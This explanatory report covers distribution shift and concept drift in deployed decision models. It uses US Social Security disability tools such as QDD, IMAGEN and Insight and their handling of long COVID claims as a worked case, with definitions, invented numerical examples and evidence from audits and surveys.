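# Distribution shift and drift in deployed AI decision systems: pre-pandemic models and long COVID disability claims

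## What distribution shift and drift are

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a machine-learning model learned from and the cases it now receives. Drift is distribution shift that develops over time after the model has gone into use. Suppose a disability agency used claims it had decided before 2020 to build a model that estimates how likely each new claim is to warrant an allowance, the decision to grant benefits. In 2022 the agency receives a claim from a person with long COVID, which means health problems that persist or appear after infection with SARS-CoV-2 and last for months or years. No claim in the training data had that cause, because the virus had not yet spread. The model still returns a score, in the same format as for a back injury.

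### What a test score covers

A supervised model learns from pairs of an input, X, and a correct output or label, Y. For a disability claim, X might hold the claimant's age, the diagnosis codes and the words of the medical file, and Y is "allow" or "deny". In practice, Y is usually an examiner's past decision, which stands in for the correct answer and is sometimes wrong. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs on the past pairs are close to the labels. The developers then test the model on pairs they held back and count how often it is right.

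That count estimates an average over one particular population of cases. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, write the average as a risk, the probability of a wrong answer. For a finite list of possible inputs it comes to

R = Σₓ P(x) Σᵧ P(y|x) · L(y, f(x))

Here f(x) is the model's answer for input x, and L is 1 when that answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. P(x) is how common the input is, and P(y|x) is how often y is the correct output for that input. Once training ends, f stays fixed, but the two probabilities depend on the world and can change. The held-back pairs estimate R only for the conditions that produced them. If either probability changes, the true error can change without affecting the old test score.

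Holzinger and Colletti (2026) lay the problem out as a grid in *Drift Happens*. Each row is a model trained on all data up to some period, and each column is a period on which they test it. The diagonal holds the ordinary test scores, and the cells to its right hold scores on later data. They filled such grids for school portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts. The models with the highest scores on the diagonal tended to get worse fastest on later data, so a high test score is poor evidence that a model will stay accurate. These models got worse faster because the features that made them accurate were often the ones that changed most.

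Theorists express the same point as an inequality. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) seeks to bound a model's error on the new distribution by its error on the old one plus a measure of the shift. Calculating such a bound requires measuring the shift, and measuring the change in P(y|x) requires correct outputs for the new cases.

### Three shifts from one identity

The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of input and correct output. The product rule of probability allows two ways of writing it:

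P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (Lee, Frenk and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to define each kind of shift by the factor that changes.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, after a packing plant closes, the agency might receive more claims from older manual workers with damaged shoulders, but each claim would warrant the same decision as before.

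In the second factorisation, label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. In a recession, more people who do not meet the standard apply, so the share of claims that warrant an allowance falls, but the files within each group, those who qualify and those who don't, look the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) was motivated by medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms, so a disease can become more common without its symptoms changing.

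Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the correct output for the same recorded input changes. For example, if an agency changes how much age counts under its rules, a file that warranted a denial in May can warrant an allowance in June. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives a change in tax law as its example.

In the risk formula, covariate shift changes the outer weights P(x), so it raises the error only if cases move towards inputs on which the model was already weak. Concept drift changes the inner term, so a model that gave the best possible answer for an input last year can give the wrong one this year, and more data from last year will not help.

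Concept drift does not require anybody to change a rule. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, show that a change in some unrecorded factor C can alter the observed P(Y|X) while the mechanism that produces Y stays exactly as it was. The reason is that P(Y|X) is itself an average:

P(Y|X) = Σ꜀ P(Y|X,c) P(c|X)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that files recording fatigue and normal blood tests all come from old causes, and one in ten warrants an allowance. A new illness then produces files with the same entries, and half of them warrant an allowance. Once the two sources are equally common, three in ten of all these files warrant an allowance, even though neither the rules nor the way people judge each illness has changed.

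The three kinds overlap, which is easy to miss from their definitions. Webb and colleagues point out that P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) changes too. In *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) use Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X), to make the general argument that if P(Y|X) changes, at least one term on the right must change too. The rule also implies that label shift will usually change P(Y|X), so much label shift also meets the definition of concept drift.

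Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish the categories by causal direction. They use "covariate shift" only where the input causes the output, as in card fraud, and "label shift" only where the output causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Webb and colleagues doubt the value of this condition because many real tasks have both types of input. Disability claims are an example, since the illness produces the symptoms in the file, but age and past work help determine the decision where the rules count them. It seems more useful to treat the three kinds of shift as descriptions of which factor changed, and to accept that several can apply to one event.

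Researchers also differ on how often the kinds of shift occur together. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside joint changes in P(X) and P(Y|X) because they considered them rarer than single kinds of shift and, at the time, impossible to solve. Bayram and colleagues write that the two often change together, and Holzinger and Colletti hold that the kinds rarely occur alone. The later view fits a new disease better, because a new disease changes who applies and can also change what a familiar set of symptoms means.

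### New case types

All of this assumes that the old data contain the inputs in question. A new case type is one that was absent, or almost absent, from the training data, so its P(x) was about zero and no longer is. Formally, this is a change in P(X) and could be classed as covariate shift, but the model had no P(Y|X) to learn for these inputs, whereas in ordinary covariate shift it has already learned one that still holds. Training penalises wrong answers only on inputs that occur, so no output for the missing inputs would have been penalised. The model's outputs for them are now a by-product of how it fit other inputs.

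Bayram and colleagues therefore expect unpredictable behaviour on inputs that the training examples did not cover. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, goes further and warns of "catastrophic failure" when new concepts appear. The severity in a given system depends a good deal on luck, because the model will do fine if the new cases happen to resemble old ones with the same correct output.

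A new kind of input is easy to confuse with a new class, meaning a new possible value of Y. Bayram and colleagues list the arrival of a new class as "concept-evolution". Long COVID claims are still either allowed or denied, so only the input is new. Whether an input looks new also depends on how it is recorded. If the claim form has no code for an illness and the examiner enters the old symptom codes, the recorded input resembles the old claims, and the new illness appears in the data as concept drift.

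### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. *CaDrift* (2026), which describes a generator of artificial drifting data, gives the usual definitions. Sudden drift happens in a single step, as when a new disability rule takes effect on a fixed date. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist until the new one takes over. For example, one claim in fifty might be of the new kind this month, and one in ten next year. In recurring drift, an earlier state returns, as with a winter peak in respiratory claims. Many papers add incremental drift, a slight change at every step, which *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Zliobaite and colleagues, 2014) illustrates with a sensor that slowly wears out. Some researchers treat this as a form of gradual drift, and "gradual" covers both from here on.

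The categories are less precise than they seem. Webb and colleagues drew several curves of changing data and found that earlier definitions could not settle which of them were gradual. They proposed measuring the magnitude of a drift (the distance between the distributions at its start and end) separately from its duration, so that the same term no longer has to cover both a small sudden change and a large slow one. The speed of a drift also depends on which series is measured. A virus can spread within weeks, while the disability claims it causes build up over years because people apply only after they have been ill for some time. Gama and colleagues do not count one-off deviations, or outliers, as drift, since a model does not need to adapt to them. A single unusual week after a postal strike would be an outlier.

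### Rival names

Most of these terms are older than the surveys that tried to unify them. Gama and colleagues, for example, cite work on concept drift from 1986. The surveys also used different names. Moreno-Torres and colleagues called inconsistent terminology "a disservice to the field" and proposed "dataset shift" for any difference between training and test distributions. Gama and colleagues used "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution over time, and "real concept drift" for a change in P(Y|X). Eight years later, Bayram and colleagues still needed two tables to list the synonyms. The rest of this report uses the terms in the left column below.

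| Term | What changes | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Anything in the joint distribution | Dataset shift; "concept drift" in its wide sense |
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, while the correct output for each input stays the same | Virtual drift, population drift |
| Label shift | The share of each correct output, while the inputs typical of each output stay the same | Prior probability shift |
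| Concept drift | The correct output for the same recorded input | Real drift, concept shift, conditional shift, class drift |

"Virtual drift" is the most ambiguous of these names. Gama and colleagues found it used for an incomplete sample of an unchanged world, for input changes that move the decision boundary, and for input changes that don't affect the target. In 2026, Barboza and colleagues used "distributional shift" only for a change in P(Y|X), which is much narrower than the meaning of "distribution shift" in this report.

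The terms "data drift" and "model drift" appear mostly in applied work. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* (Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues, 2024) uses both, along with "covariate shift" and "concept drift", to describe how the pandemic affected hospital data and the models that depended on it. "Model drift" is a misleading term, because the model itself usually hasn't changed.

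The three-way division itself is settled. Holzinger and Colletti use it with the same three names as the table. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) also use it in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback*, but call the third kind "real concept drift". They also distinguish data corruption, an upstream fault that alters the recorded inputs. For example, a scanner that drops the last page of every file changes P(X), but a model should not adapt to that change.

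### Accuracy, AUROC and calibration

Whether a shift has done harm depends partly on the measure of performance. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches the correct output. A model that returns scores needs a cut-off, such as "allow" above 0.5, before its accuracy can be calculated.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means the model ranks every positive case above every negative one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it.

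Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 claims it scores at 0.2 will warrant an allowance.

These do not always change together. In this invented example, a model scores every claim either 0.2 or 0.8, and the agency receives 500 claims in each of two quarters.

| Score | Claims, first quarter | Of these, warrant an allowance | Claims, second quarter | Of these, warrant an allowance |
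|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 250 | 50 (20%) | 160 | 80 (50%) |
| 0.8 | 250 | 200 (80%) | 340 | 320 (94%) |

In both quarters, 80% of the claims that warrant an allowance score 0.8, and 80% of the others score 0.2. A random pair of one positive and one negative claim is in the right order with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and tied with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Ties count as half, so AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 in each quarter. Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 is also the same, at 400 correct out of 500. The scores are perfectly calibrated in the first quarter but badly miscalibrated in the second. If the agency denies the low-scoring claims, one denial in five is wrong in the first quarter and one in two in the second.

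The change between the quarters is pure label shift, because the share of claims that warrant an allowance rose from 50% to 80% while the distributions of scores for claims that do and do not warrant one stayed the same. AUROC depends only on those two distributions, so label shift alone cannot change it, and a fall in AUROC must have at least one other cause.

Lee and colleagues report such a fall. They trained models to predict whether a student will answer the next exercise correctly, each on a single school year between 2019 and 2024, and then tested them on later years. The most stable model, with about 2,000 adjustable parameters, lost roughly 0.03 of AUROC, while the largest, with over 12 million, lost about 0.17. The share of correct answers on the platform also dropped over the period, from 73% to 66%, but this cannot by itself explain the loss. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss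 to concept drift. They may be right, but nobody can tell from AUROC alone whether students had started to learn differently or the platform had started to serve a different mix of students.

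## How US disability claims are decided and where models are used

In the United States, the Social Security Administration (SSA) runs two federal disability programmes for people whose health keeps them from working. Social Security Disability Insurance, created in 1956, covers people with a sufficient work record and bases payments on their past earnings. Supplemental Security Income, created in 1972, covers people in financial need, whatever their work record. Both use the same medical and vocational test, and neither pays for partial disability.

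### The five steps

By law, an adult is disabled if a physical or mental impairment prevents any "substantial gainful activity" and will either end in death or last at least 12 months. Examiners apply this definition by working through five questions in order, stopping as soon as an answer settles the claim. SSA officials explained the process at a workshop in April 2026, and their slides are in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record in the Context of Social Security* (2026).

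| Step | Question | What settles the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the claimant earn more than a set limit ($1,690 a month in 2026, or $2,830 for blind claimants)? | Yes: deny |
| 2 | Does the claimant have a severe, medically determinable impairment that lasts long enough? | No: deny |
| 3 | Does the impairment meet or medically equal a listing? | Yes: allow |
| 4 | Can the claimant still do past work? | Yes: deny |
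| 5 | Can the claimant adjust to other work? | Yes: deny. No: allow |

Step 2 has three requirements. The examiner first looks for a medically determinable impairment, meaning an abnormality of body or mind that accepted clinical or laboratory techniques can show. The evidence must be objective, meaning signs, laboratory findings or both, and must come from an acceptable source such as a licensed physician or psychologist. The examiner cannot use a claimant's own account of symptoms, a diagnosis or a doctor's opinion to establish an impairment. Once objective evidence has established one, the examiner also considers the rest of the file. This requirement can be hard to meet for a patient whose main complaint is fatigue and whose tests come back normal. SSA has issued separate guidance on COVID-19 claims.

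The impairment must also be severe, meaning it significantly limits the person's ability to do basic work activities. Age, education and work experience do not count at this step. Unless the impairment is likely to cause death, it must also have lasted 12 months or be likely to last that long. If the person fell ill recently, this requires a forecast. Doctors can base the forecast on earlier patients if the disease has been known for decades, but when a disease is six months old, nobody has yet observed a patient for a year.

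At step 3 the examiner compares the claim with the Listing of Impairments, which describes, for each major body system, conditions that SSA considers severe enough to prevent any gainful activity regardless of age, education or work experience. A claim can match a listing exactly or "medically equal" it. SSA calls this a "screen in" step because a claim that does neither goes on to the last two steps instead of being denied.

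Those steps depend on residual functional capacity, the most that a person can still do in a work setting. The examiner estimates it from all the evidence and all the person's impairments, including those too mild to count as severe. The examiner then compares the estimate with the demands of the claimant's past work, either as the claimant did it or as people generally do it in the national economy. If the claimant can't do past work, the examiner asks whether they could adjust to another job, and at this step age, education and work experience count. Children who apply for Supplemental Security Income go through a shorter, three-step test, which compares how they function with how healthy children of the same age do.

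Examiners look up what jobs demand in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which was last updated in 1991 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). This part of the standard has therefore not kept up with changes in work since then. SSA committed over $300 million to a replacement between fiscal years 2012 and 2024 but has not fully implemented it, and must revise its regulations before it can. Switching to the new job data could cause sudden concept drift at step 5.

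The sequence also limits what a model can learn from past decisions. If a training label records only "allow" or "deny", it leaves out the step that settled the claim. Of two claimants with the same "deny" label, one may have had no laboratory finding, while the other had plenty of evidence but could still do desk work. If researchers later develop a test for the first person's illness, similar claims may start to succeed, but the test would not affect the second kind of denial.

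### Who makes the decision

An SSA field office first checks whether a claim meets the non-medical requirements. It then sends the electronic file to Disability Determination Services, a state agency that SSA funds and whose examiners must follow SSA policy. The agency collects medical records from the sources the claimant names and makes the initial decision. A denied claimant can ask for a reconsideration, which the same agency handles. The next level is a hearing before a federal administrative law judge. SSA's Appeals Council can review the judge's decision, and the claimant can eventually go to federal court.

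SSA also checks periodically whether people who already receive benefits still qualify. State agencies used to do the medical part of these checks, but in March 2026 Financial Express' *How will Social Security's new disability benefit review changes affect millions?* described SSA's plan to bring this work in-house. The states keep initial claims and reconsiderations, so state examiners still make the decisions that matter most for a model of new claims.

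The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (2025) describes significant variation in practices and outcomes between state agencies, even though they all follow the same policy. Judges differed even more, and for many years some granted 10% of their cases while others granted 90%. SSA has since made judges more consistent, partly through data analytics, but variation remains. Some of the variation may come from differences in the cases, but the outcome recorded for a past claim still depends partly on who decided it. A model trained on those outcomes can learn local habits along with the national rules.

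Software also affects the labels. At the initial level, examiners must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), which takes them through the five steps on a series of screens and produces the official explanation of the decision. eCAT makes no predictions, but Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that its design influences outcomes. In one version, SSA changed the software so that examiners could no longer inadvertently let a particular vocational rule direct a decision, although the regulation stayed the same. If that change altered any outcomes, files with identical contents would have different labels before and after the update. This would be a small, real-world case of the drift caused by an unrecorded factor that Barboza and colleagues described.

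The caseload has changed too. According to a Social Security Administration (2022) research note, state agencies received almost 2 million cases in fiscal year 2000, 2.5 million in 2008 and almost 3.2 million in 2011, after which the number fell year after year. The peak came soon after a deep recession, which may have changed the mix of claims as well as their number. Of the two, only a change in the mix would be distribution shift, because a model's average error does not depend on how many claims arrive.

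### What the models do to a claim

The Social Security Administration (SSA) has used predictive models in its disability programmes for decades. The best known is the model behind Quick Disability Determinations (QDD), which has operated nationally since February 2008. It screens initial applications for claims where an allowance is very likely and the medical evidence is easy to obtain. In a January 2024 AI inventory, SSA said the model's scores are based on historical data from application forms completed by millions of people. The process therefore relies heavily on what applicants write about themselves, when the state agency may not yet have their medical records.

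A claim that QDD selects moves up the queue, so the examiner can start on it early. According to the Social Security Administration's page *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)*, some claims are approved in days instead of months. A second fast track, Compassionate Allowances, also uses technology to identify people with the most severe disabilities.

QDD does not deny claims. If the model misses a claim that it should have selected, the claim goes through the ordinary process, so the claimant loses priority and waits longer. The delay can be serious for somebody without an income. First decisions took 185 days on average in late 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* (2026). If the model selects a weak claim, examiners spend some of their priority time on it, but the claim must still meet the same legal standard.

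The same model scores can have different consequences depending on how an agency uses them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency receives 100,000 claims a quarter, including 1,000 long COVID claims, of which 400 should be allowed. Its model scores every long COVID claim at 0.12. If the agency uses the model to fast-track claims that score above 0.9, the 400 claimants wait in the ordinary queue, where an examiner can still allow their claims. If it instead denied every claim that scores below 0.5, it would wrongly deny all 400. Only the first arrangement resembles QDD.

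The Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation tool (IMAGEN) uses natural language processing, the automated analysis of written text, to turn medical records into data that an examiner can search and view. One person's records can exceed 1,000 pages, about 80% of them in an unstructured format, and a study cited by the National Academy of Social Insurance estimated that half of the evidence repeats reports from earlier visits. At one large medical facility, the length of outpatient records grew by 60% between 2009 and 2018, which is a drift in the inputs to any tool that reads them.

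Examiners still decide the claims that IMAGEN processes, but an error by IMAGEN could matter more than one by QDD because Step 2 depends on objective evidence. If IMAGEN fails to bring up a relevant laboratory result on page 700 of a file, an examiner under pressure who relies on the tool could issue a denial that a full reading would have prevented. How often this happens, if at all, depends on how examiners use the tool. SSA also had larger ambitions for IMAGEN, describing it in 2024 as a foundation for "machine-based decisional guidance".

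At the hearing level, Insight analyses the text of a draft decision and other case data, and alerts the judge or the judge's staff to possible problems, such as an inconsistency or a gap in the reasoning that the regulations require. The Appeals Council uses it to look for similar problems in decisions that judges have already issued. Since Insight's input is a written decision, changes in the rules and in how judges write can affect it more directly than changes in who applies.

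The 2024 inventory also listed several less familiar models that affect disability cases:

- One model finds claims that are likely to succeed at a hearing and refers them to judges or senior adjudicators for priority review, much as QDD does at the initial level.
- Another flags existing beneficiaries whose health has probably improved, so that SSA can review whether they still qualify.
- A group of review models picks decisions with a high likelihood of error, including denials, and sends them for a quality check.

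The last group matters for drift because quality review is one place where SSA could notice that examiners are denying a new kind of claim too often. But if the review models learned from the errors of earlier years, they may be poor at spotting a new kind of error, and those denials would be less likely to reach a reviewer.

### Which tools are in use

The public record on current use is clearest for QDD, which SSA describes as in national use, with a model that is still being refined. The National Academy of Social Insurance reported in April 2025 that some state examiners used IMAGEN for initial claims, reconsiderations and continuing reviews, and that Insight was in use at hearings and at the Appeals Council. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes a project of just under $2 million, active since October 2024,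 to improve IMAGEN and the national case processing system. One of the project's aims is to flag possible problems in the reasoning behind a decision, which would give examiners feedback similar to what Insight already gives judges.

SSA publishes an inventory of its AI uses, as federal agencies must. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial register that draws on the consolidated government file for 2025, counts 33 uses at SSA. Nine are labeled "high-impact", which obliges an agency to test the system, assess its effects on people's rights, monitor it and offer a way to appeal. It is harder to tell whether agencies do this, because they gave no statement about continuing monitoring for 318 of the 445 high-impact systems across the government. Agencies may or may not be monitoring those 318 systems, and the count doesn't show how many are SSA's.

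SSA's AI strategy of September 2025 goes beyond disability tools, covering business value, staff skills, technology and data, and oversight. In August 2026, SSA asked the public for ideas for a new strategy. FedScoop's *SSA seeks direction for new enterprise AI strategy* noted that month that the 2025 strategy does not mention agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The only agentic use in SSA's latest AI inventory at that time was a tool for software developers that SSA had not yet deployed, so the inventory listed no AI agent that decides disability claims. MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, reported in June 2026 that frontline employees used a generative AI chatbot every day to find and quote SSA's policies.

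By late 2026, the Social Security Administration's (SSA) page on artificial intelligence was titled *Super intelligence at Social Security* and stated that the agency had used "super intelligence" for more than 20 years. The strategy and inventory it links to still have "artificial intelligence" in their titles. The new term covers the old statistical models and is not evidence that SSA has replaced them with something more capable.

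### The audit of the 2020 QDD model

The most detailed outside evidence on any of these tools is an August 2023 report by the research firm Abt Associates on an audit of the 2020 version of the QDD model. The audit covered 5.5 million people who filed claims between August 2020 and May 2022. Examiners quickly allowed 557,353 of them, about one in ten, at the listings step. This period is useful here because it begins a few months into the pandemic and ends when many people had been ill with long COVID for over a year.

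Text terms made up over 99% of the model's inputs, so its output is sensitive to the words applicants use. The audit drew attention to misspellings. A model that treats each string of letters as a separate input handles "lukemia" and "leukaemia" as different terms, although a person would see at once that they mean the same illness. The misspelt word has its own weight from training, or none if it never appeared there. The name of a new illness causes a similar problem, but it affects every applicant who has the illness, however well they spell.

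People with cancer were 5% of the applicants but 38% of those whom examiners quickly allowed at the listings step. Five per cent of 5.5 million applicants is 275,000 people, and 38% of the 557,353 quick allowances is about 212,000. Roughly three in four applicants with cancer were therefore quickly allowed at this step, compared with about one in fifteen of all other applicants. The percentages are rounded, so the true rates could differ by several points, but the gap would still be large.

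A model could achieve a good overall AUROC largely by recognising the vocabulary of cancer, so a high AUROC would be weak evidence that it can rank rarer conditions. A low QDD score for a long COVID claim may also be correct. QDD is meant to identify claims that are likely to succeed quickly, and a claimant who qualifies only at step 5, after a careful assessment of remaining capacity for work, is not an obvious candidate even if the claim is sound. To show that the model had failed on long COVID, an evaluator would need to find claims that deserved a quick allowance but scored too low for the fast track.

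The audit also found that the model lags behind changes in practice. Some lag is unavoidable in any model that learns from past decisions, because people must first file claims that reflect a change, examiners must decide them, and SSA must retrain the model on the results.

SSA responds to this problem by retraining the model. In the 2024 inventory, it stated that it "routinely refines" the model to reflect recent applicants, and the current QDD page makes a similar commitment. This is compatible with the audit, since regular updates would shorten the lag without removing it, by an amount that depends on how often they happen. If the 2020 version scored claims throughout the audit period, SSA left it in place for about 21 months, and a model built in 2020 could have learned very little about long COVID from decided claims. This is an inference from the dates, and SSA may have made smaller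 adjustments in between.

### What SSA has not made public

SSA's public descriptions of QDD omit the dates of the claims used to train the current model and how often SSA updates it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many years of long COVID claims, if any, the model was trained on.

Measured results are also scarce. US senators Wyden and Crapo wrote to SSA to ask which metrics it used to judge the success of IMAGEN and Insight, and under what circumstances it would stop using them. The descriptions in the 2024 inventory give each tool's purpose but no error rates. SSA's chief AI officer, Brian Peltier, told an industry forum in June 2026 that agencies should keep testing AI systems and sampling their output after deployment, according to MeriTalk. He was speaking mainly about agentic AI, so his remarks are weak evidence of what SSA does with a statistical model from 2008.

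There are no known published results on how QDD, IMAGEN or Insight performs on long COVID claims, and no known documented failures. SSA's research note on QDD covers fiscal years 2015 to 2020. That period ended in September 2020, too early for many long COVID claims to have arrived. The claims that Abt Associates examined probably included some. SSA also publishes data files on its fast-track processes for outside researchers. To test the models with such data, researchers would need a reliable way to identify long COVID claims, which is difficult if applicants and examiners recorded the illness under the names of its symptoms.

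## What long COVID changed in disability claims

Long COVID claims are hard to pick out of disability data partly because the illness takes many forms. The 2022 federal working definition covers signs, symptoms and conditions that are present four weeks or more after infection, may affect several body systems, and may alternately relapse and improve. Under this definition, long COVID is "not one condition" but many that may overlap. The National Academies' *Long-Term Health Effects of COVID-19* (2024), a report that SSA requested, quotes the definition and notes that it continues to evolve.

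### What claimants report

The symptoms that matter most for a disability claim are those that limit sustained work. Fatigue may persist or come and go. In post-exertional malaise, symptoms get worse after physical, cognitive or emotional effort. Many people also have trouble concentrating, remembering or processing information, often called "brain fog". Someone with these symptoms might manage a two-hour medical examination and then spend two days in bed, so the examiner's file could overstate what they can do in a full working week. The Social Security Administration's *Evaluating Cases with Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* asks examiners to consider both stamina and endurance when they assess remaining capacity for work.

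No single test can confirm long COVID. Commonly used definitions require that nothing else explains the symptoms, according to *Six Years of COVID-19*, a 2026 review, so doctors have to rule out other illnesses. DisabilitySecrets, a commercial legal site, warns applicants that many of the symptoms also don't show up on X-rays or blood panels. This is a serious problem for a claim because the law does not allow a finding of disability based on symptoms alone.

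Some claimants do have objective findings. The Social Security Administration's 2023 guide for health professionals, *Long COVID*, gives examples such as newly developed diabetes and orthostatic intolerance, in which symptoms worsen when a person stays upright and ease when they lie down. The agency asks doctors to send all their findings, including negative ones, and says that a diagnosis does not require a positive viral test. Two people with the same work limitations can therefore have very different files, depending on what their doctors looked for.

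The National Academies report that long COVID symptoms resolve within six months for many people but last 12 months or more for some. The disability standard generally requires an impairment lasting 12 months, whereas the federal definition of long COVID requires four weeks of symptoms. Most counts of long COVID therefore include many people who could not qualify for benefits.

### How many people have it

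Estimates of long COVID prevalence vary widely. In one survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 6.9% of adults in 2022 had had long COVID at some point and 3.4% had it when they answered. A second CDC survey put the prevalence at 7.5% in June 2022, about twice the first survey's 3.4% for that year, and at 5.9% in January 2023 and 6.8% in January 2024. *Global prevalence of post-COVID-19 condition (Long COVID)*, a 2026 meta-analysis, still treats the exact prevalence as uncertain and examines how estimates vary with the case definition and the length of follow-up.

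In 2026, Jiazi Tian and colleagues published *Long COVID Persistence and Surveillance Gaps Across 58 US Hospitals* in *JAMA Network Open*, using medical records instead of survey answers. They ran an algorithm over the records of 457,950 patients who had tested positive for COVID-19, looking for conditions that appeared after the infection and that earlier illnesses could not explain. *Long Covid Burden Continues to Grow, Doubling Current Surveillance Estimates*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the work, reports that 16.3% of the patients had long COVID, with regional rates from 13.6% to 22.7%. About nine in ten of those with long COVID developed chronic problems, as CIDRAP's *Long COVID may affect 1 in 6 infected patients* also reported. The 16.3% is a share of patients with a recorded infection, so it isn't directly comparable with the surveys' shares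 of all adults.

The main finding is that there are about twice as many long COVID cases as diagnosis codes show, but accounts of the comparison conflict. The press release states that the diagnosis code captures fewer than 7% of patients with long COVID. Bloomberg Law's *Long Covid Underdiagnosis Poses Broader Care, Coverage Hurdles* (2026) instead states that the code identifies 7% of all COVID-19 patients as having long COVID, while the algorithm identifies 16%. Only the second version fits the other figures. If 16.3% corresponds to 18 million Americans, 7% corresponds to nearly 8 million, which leaves about 10 million without the code. The press release also gives the number missed as "over 10 million", but if the code captured only 7% of long COVID patients, it would miss almost 17 million.

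Neither account makes clear whether the 7% comes from the same 58 hospitals. If it doesn't, differences between the patients could explain part of the gap. The algorithm was also only 80% accurate in an earlier study. The researchers consider their figures an undercount because they exclude undocumented infections. Including those infections would add to the number of cases, but people with a recorded infection may have been sicker than average, so 16.3% may be too high a rate for everyone who caught the virus.

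By these figures, long COVID was common enough to matter to a disability agency, though they don't measure how many valid claims it produced. About 22% of adults with long COVID reported significant activity limitations in January 2024, but SSA's test, an inability to do any substantial work, is much stricter. The National Academies also note that applications to SSA stayed flat while self-reported disability rose. The mix of claims can change while the total stays flat, so an agency that tracked only the number of applications could have missed the new illness.

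### Changes in the content of claims

The most visible change is in vocabulary. Patients coined the term "long COVID" on social media in 2020. Doctors and agencies added "post-acute sequelae of SARS-CoV-2", "post-COVID condition", "long haulers syndrome" and other names, any of which may appear in a medical record. The new terms change P(X), but because they were absent from pre-pandemic claims, the change belongs with new case types more than with ordinary covariate shift.

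The word "COVID" alone is a poor marker of long COVID. Some people mention it because they are at high risk from infection, which does not count as an impairment. Others mention it to explain why a clinic cancelled their appointments. An applicant with long COVID who writes only "tired all the time, can't think straight" uses no new words. In such claims, P(Y|X) changes because the people who use these familiar words now have a different mix of illnesses.

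Medical coding changed next. Doctors and hospitals record diagnoses in ICD-10-CM, the US version of an international classification of diseases. It had no specific code for long COVID until U09.9 took effect in October 2021. Before then, a state health department could not have counted hospital patients with long COVID statewide. Staneva and Dobbs (2023), in *An Ongoing Battle from a Forgotten War*, used the new code to make that count in Mississippi and found 1,213 patients in the code's first year.

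For a model that reads these codes, P(X) changed suddenly in October 2021, even though the patients were no different from those in September. P(Y|X) could also have changed for the older codes. If doctors had been entering long COVID as "fatigue" and then moved some of those patients to U09.9, the patients still coded as fatigue would be a different group, and a different share of them might qualify for benefits.

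Not all doctors adopted the code, U09.9. Gary Kaplan, who treats long COVID patients, told Bloomberg Law that insurers are more likely to deny a long COVID diagnosis. He said they much more readily accept myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), an older diagnosis with similar symptoms, when a patient is going on disability. Doctors also have little reason to enter U09.9 when there is no dedicated treatment to bill for. Kaplan was describing insurers, not SSA, but SSA collects records from the same doctors. A claimant's long COVID may therefore reach SSA labeled as an illness that was already in SSA's training data.

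Some patient groups may also receive the code less often than others. The National Academies cite a study in which Black and Hispanic Americans appeared to have more symptoms and health problems related to long COVID than white Americans but were less likely to receive the diagnosis. A model that relied on U09.9 to identify the illness would then miss more of their claims.

Access to tests and care changed in both directions. Tests became widely available and then scarce again. According to Mass General Brigham, most infections have gone undocumented since widespread testing ended. More files now lack a positive test, which is a change in P(X). When most people with symptoms took a test, the lack of a positive result was some evidence that the claimant had not had COVID-19, but it is much weaker evidence now. For a model that receives only "no positive test", this weakening can be concept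 drift.

Gaps in treatment are a similar case. Before the pandemic, an examiner might have taken a year without appointments as a sign that the symptoms were tolerable. The Social Security Administration asks examiners to consider whether closed clinics, quarantine, or the loss of a job or insurance kept the person from treatment. If the data do not record the reason for a gap, the same gap can therefore support a different decision than it did before the pandemic. This drift is partly temporary, so a model that learned from 2021 files to ignore gaps in care could be wrong again once clinics reopened.

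Medical knowledge also changed, and the type of shift depends on what Y stands for. An examiner in August 2020 had little basis for a forecast about a claimant who had been ill for five months, while an examiner with the same file in 2024 had several years of research to draw on. If Y is the examiner's recorded decision, the same input can now have a different label, which is concept drift. If Y is whether the claimant would in fact be unable to work for 12 months, the new research showed that some of the old labels were wrong but changed nothing about the claimant.

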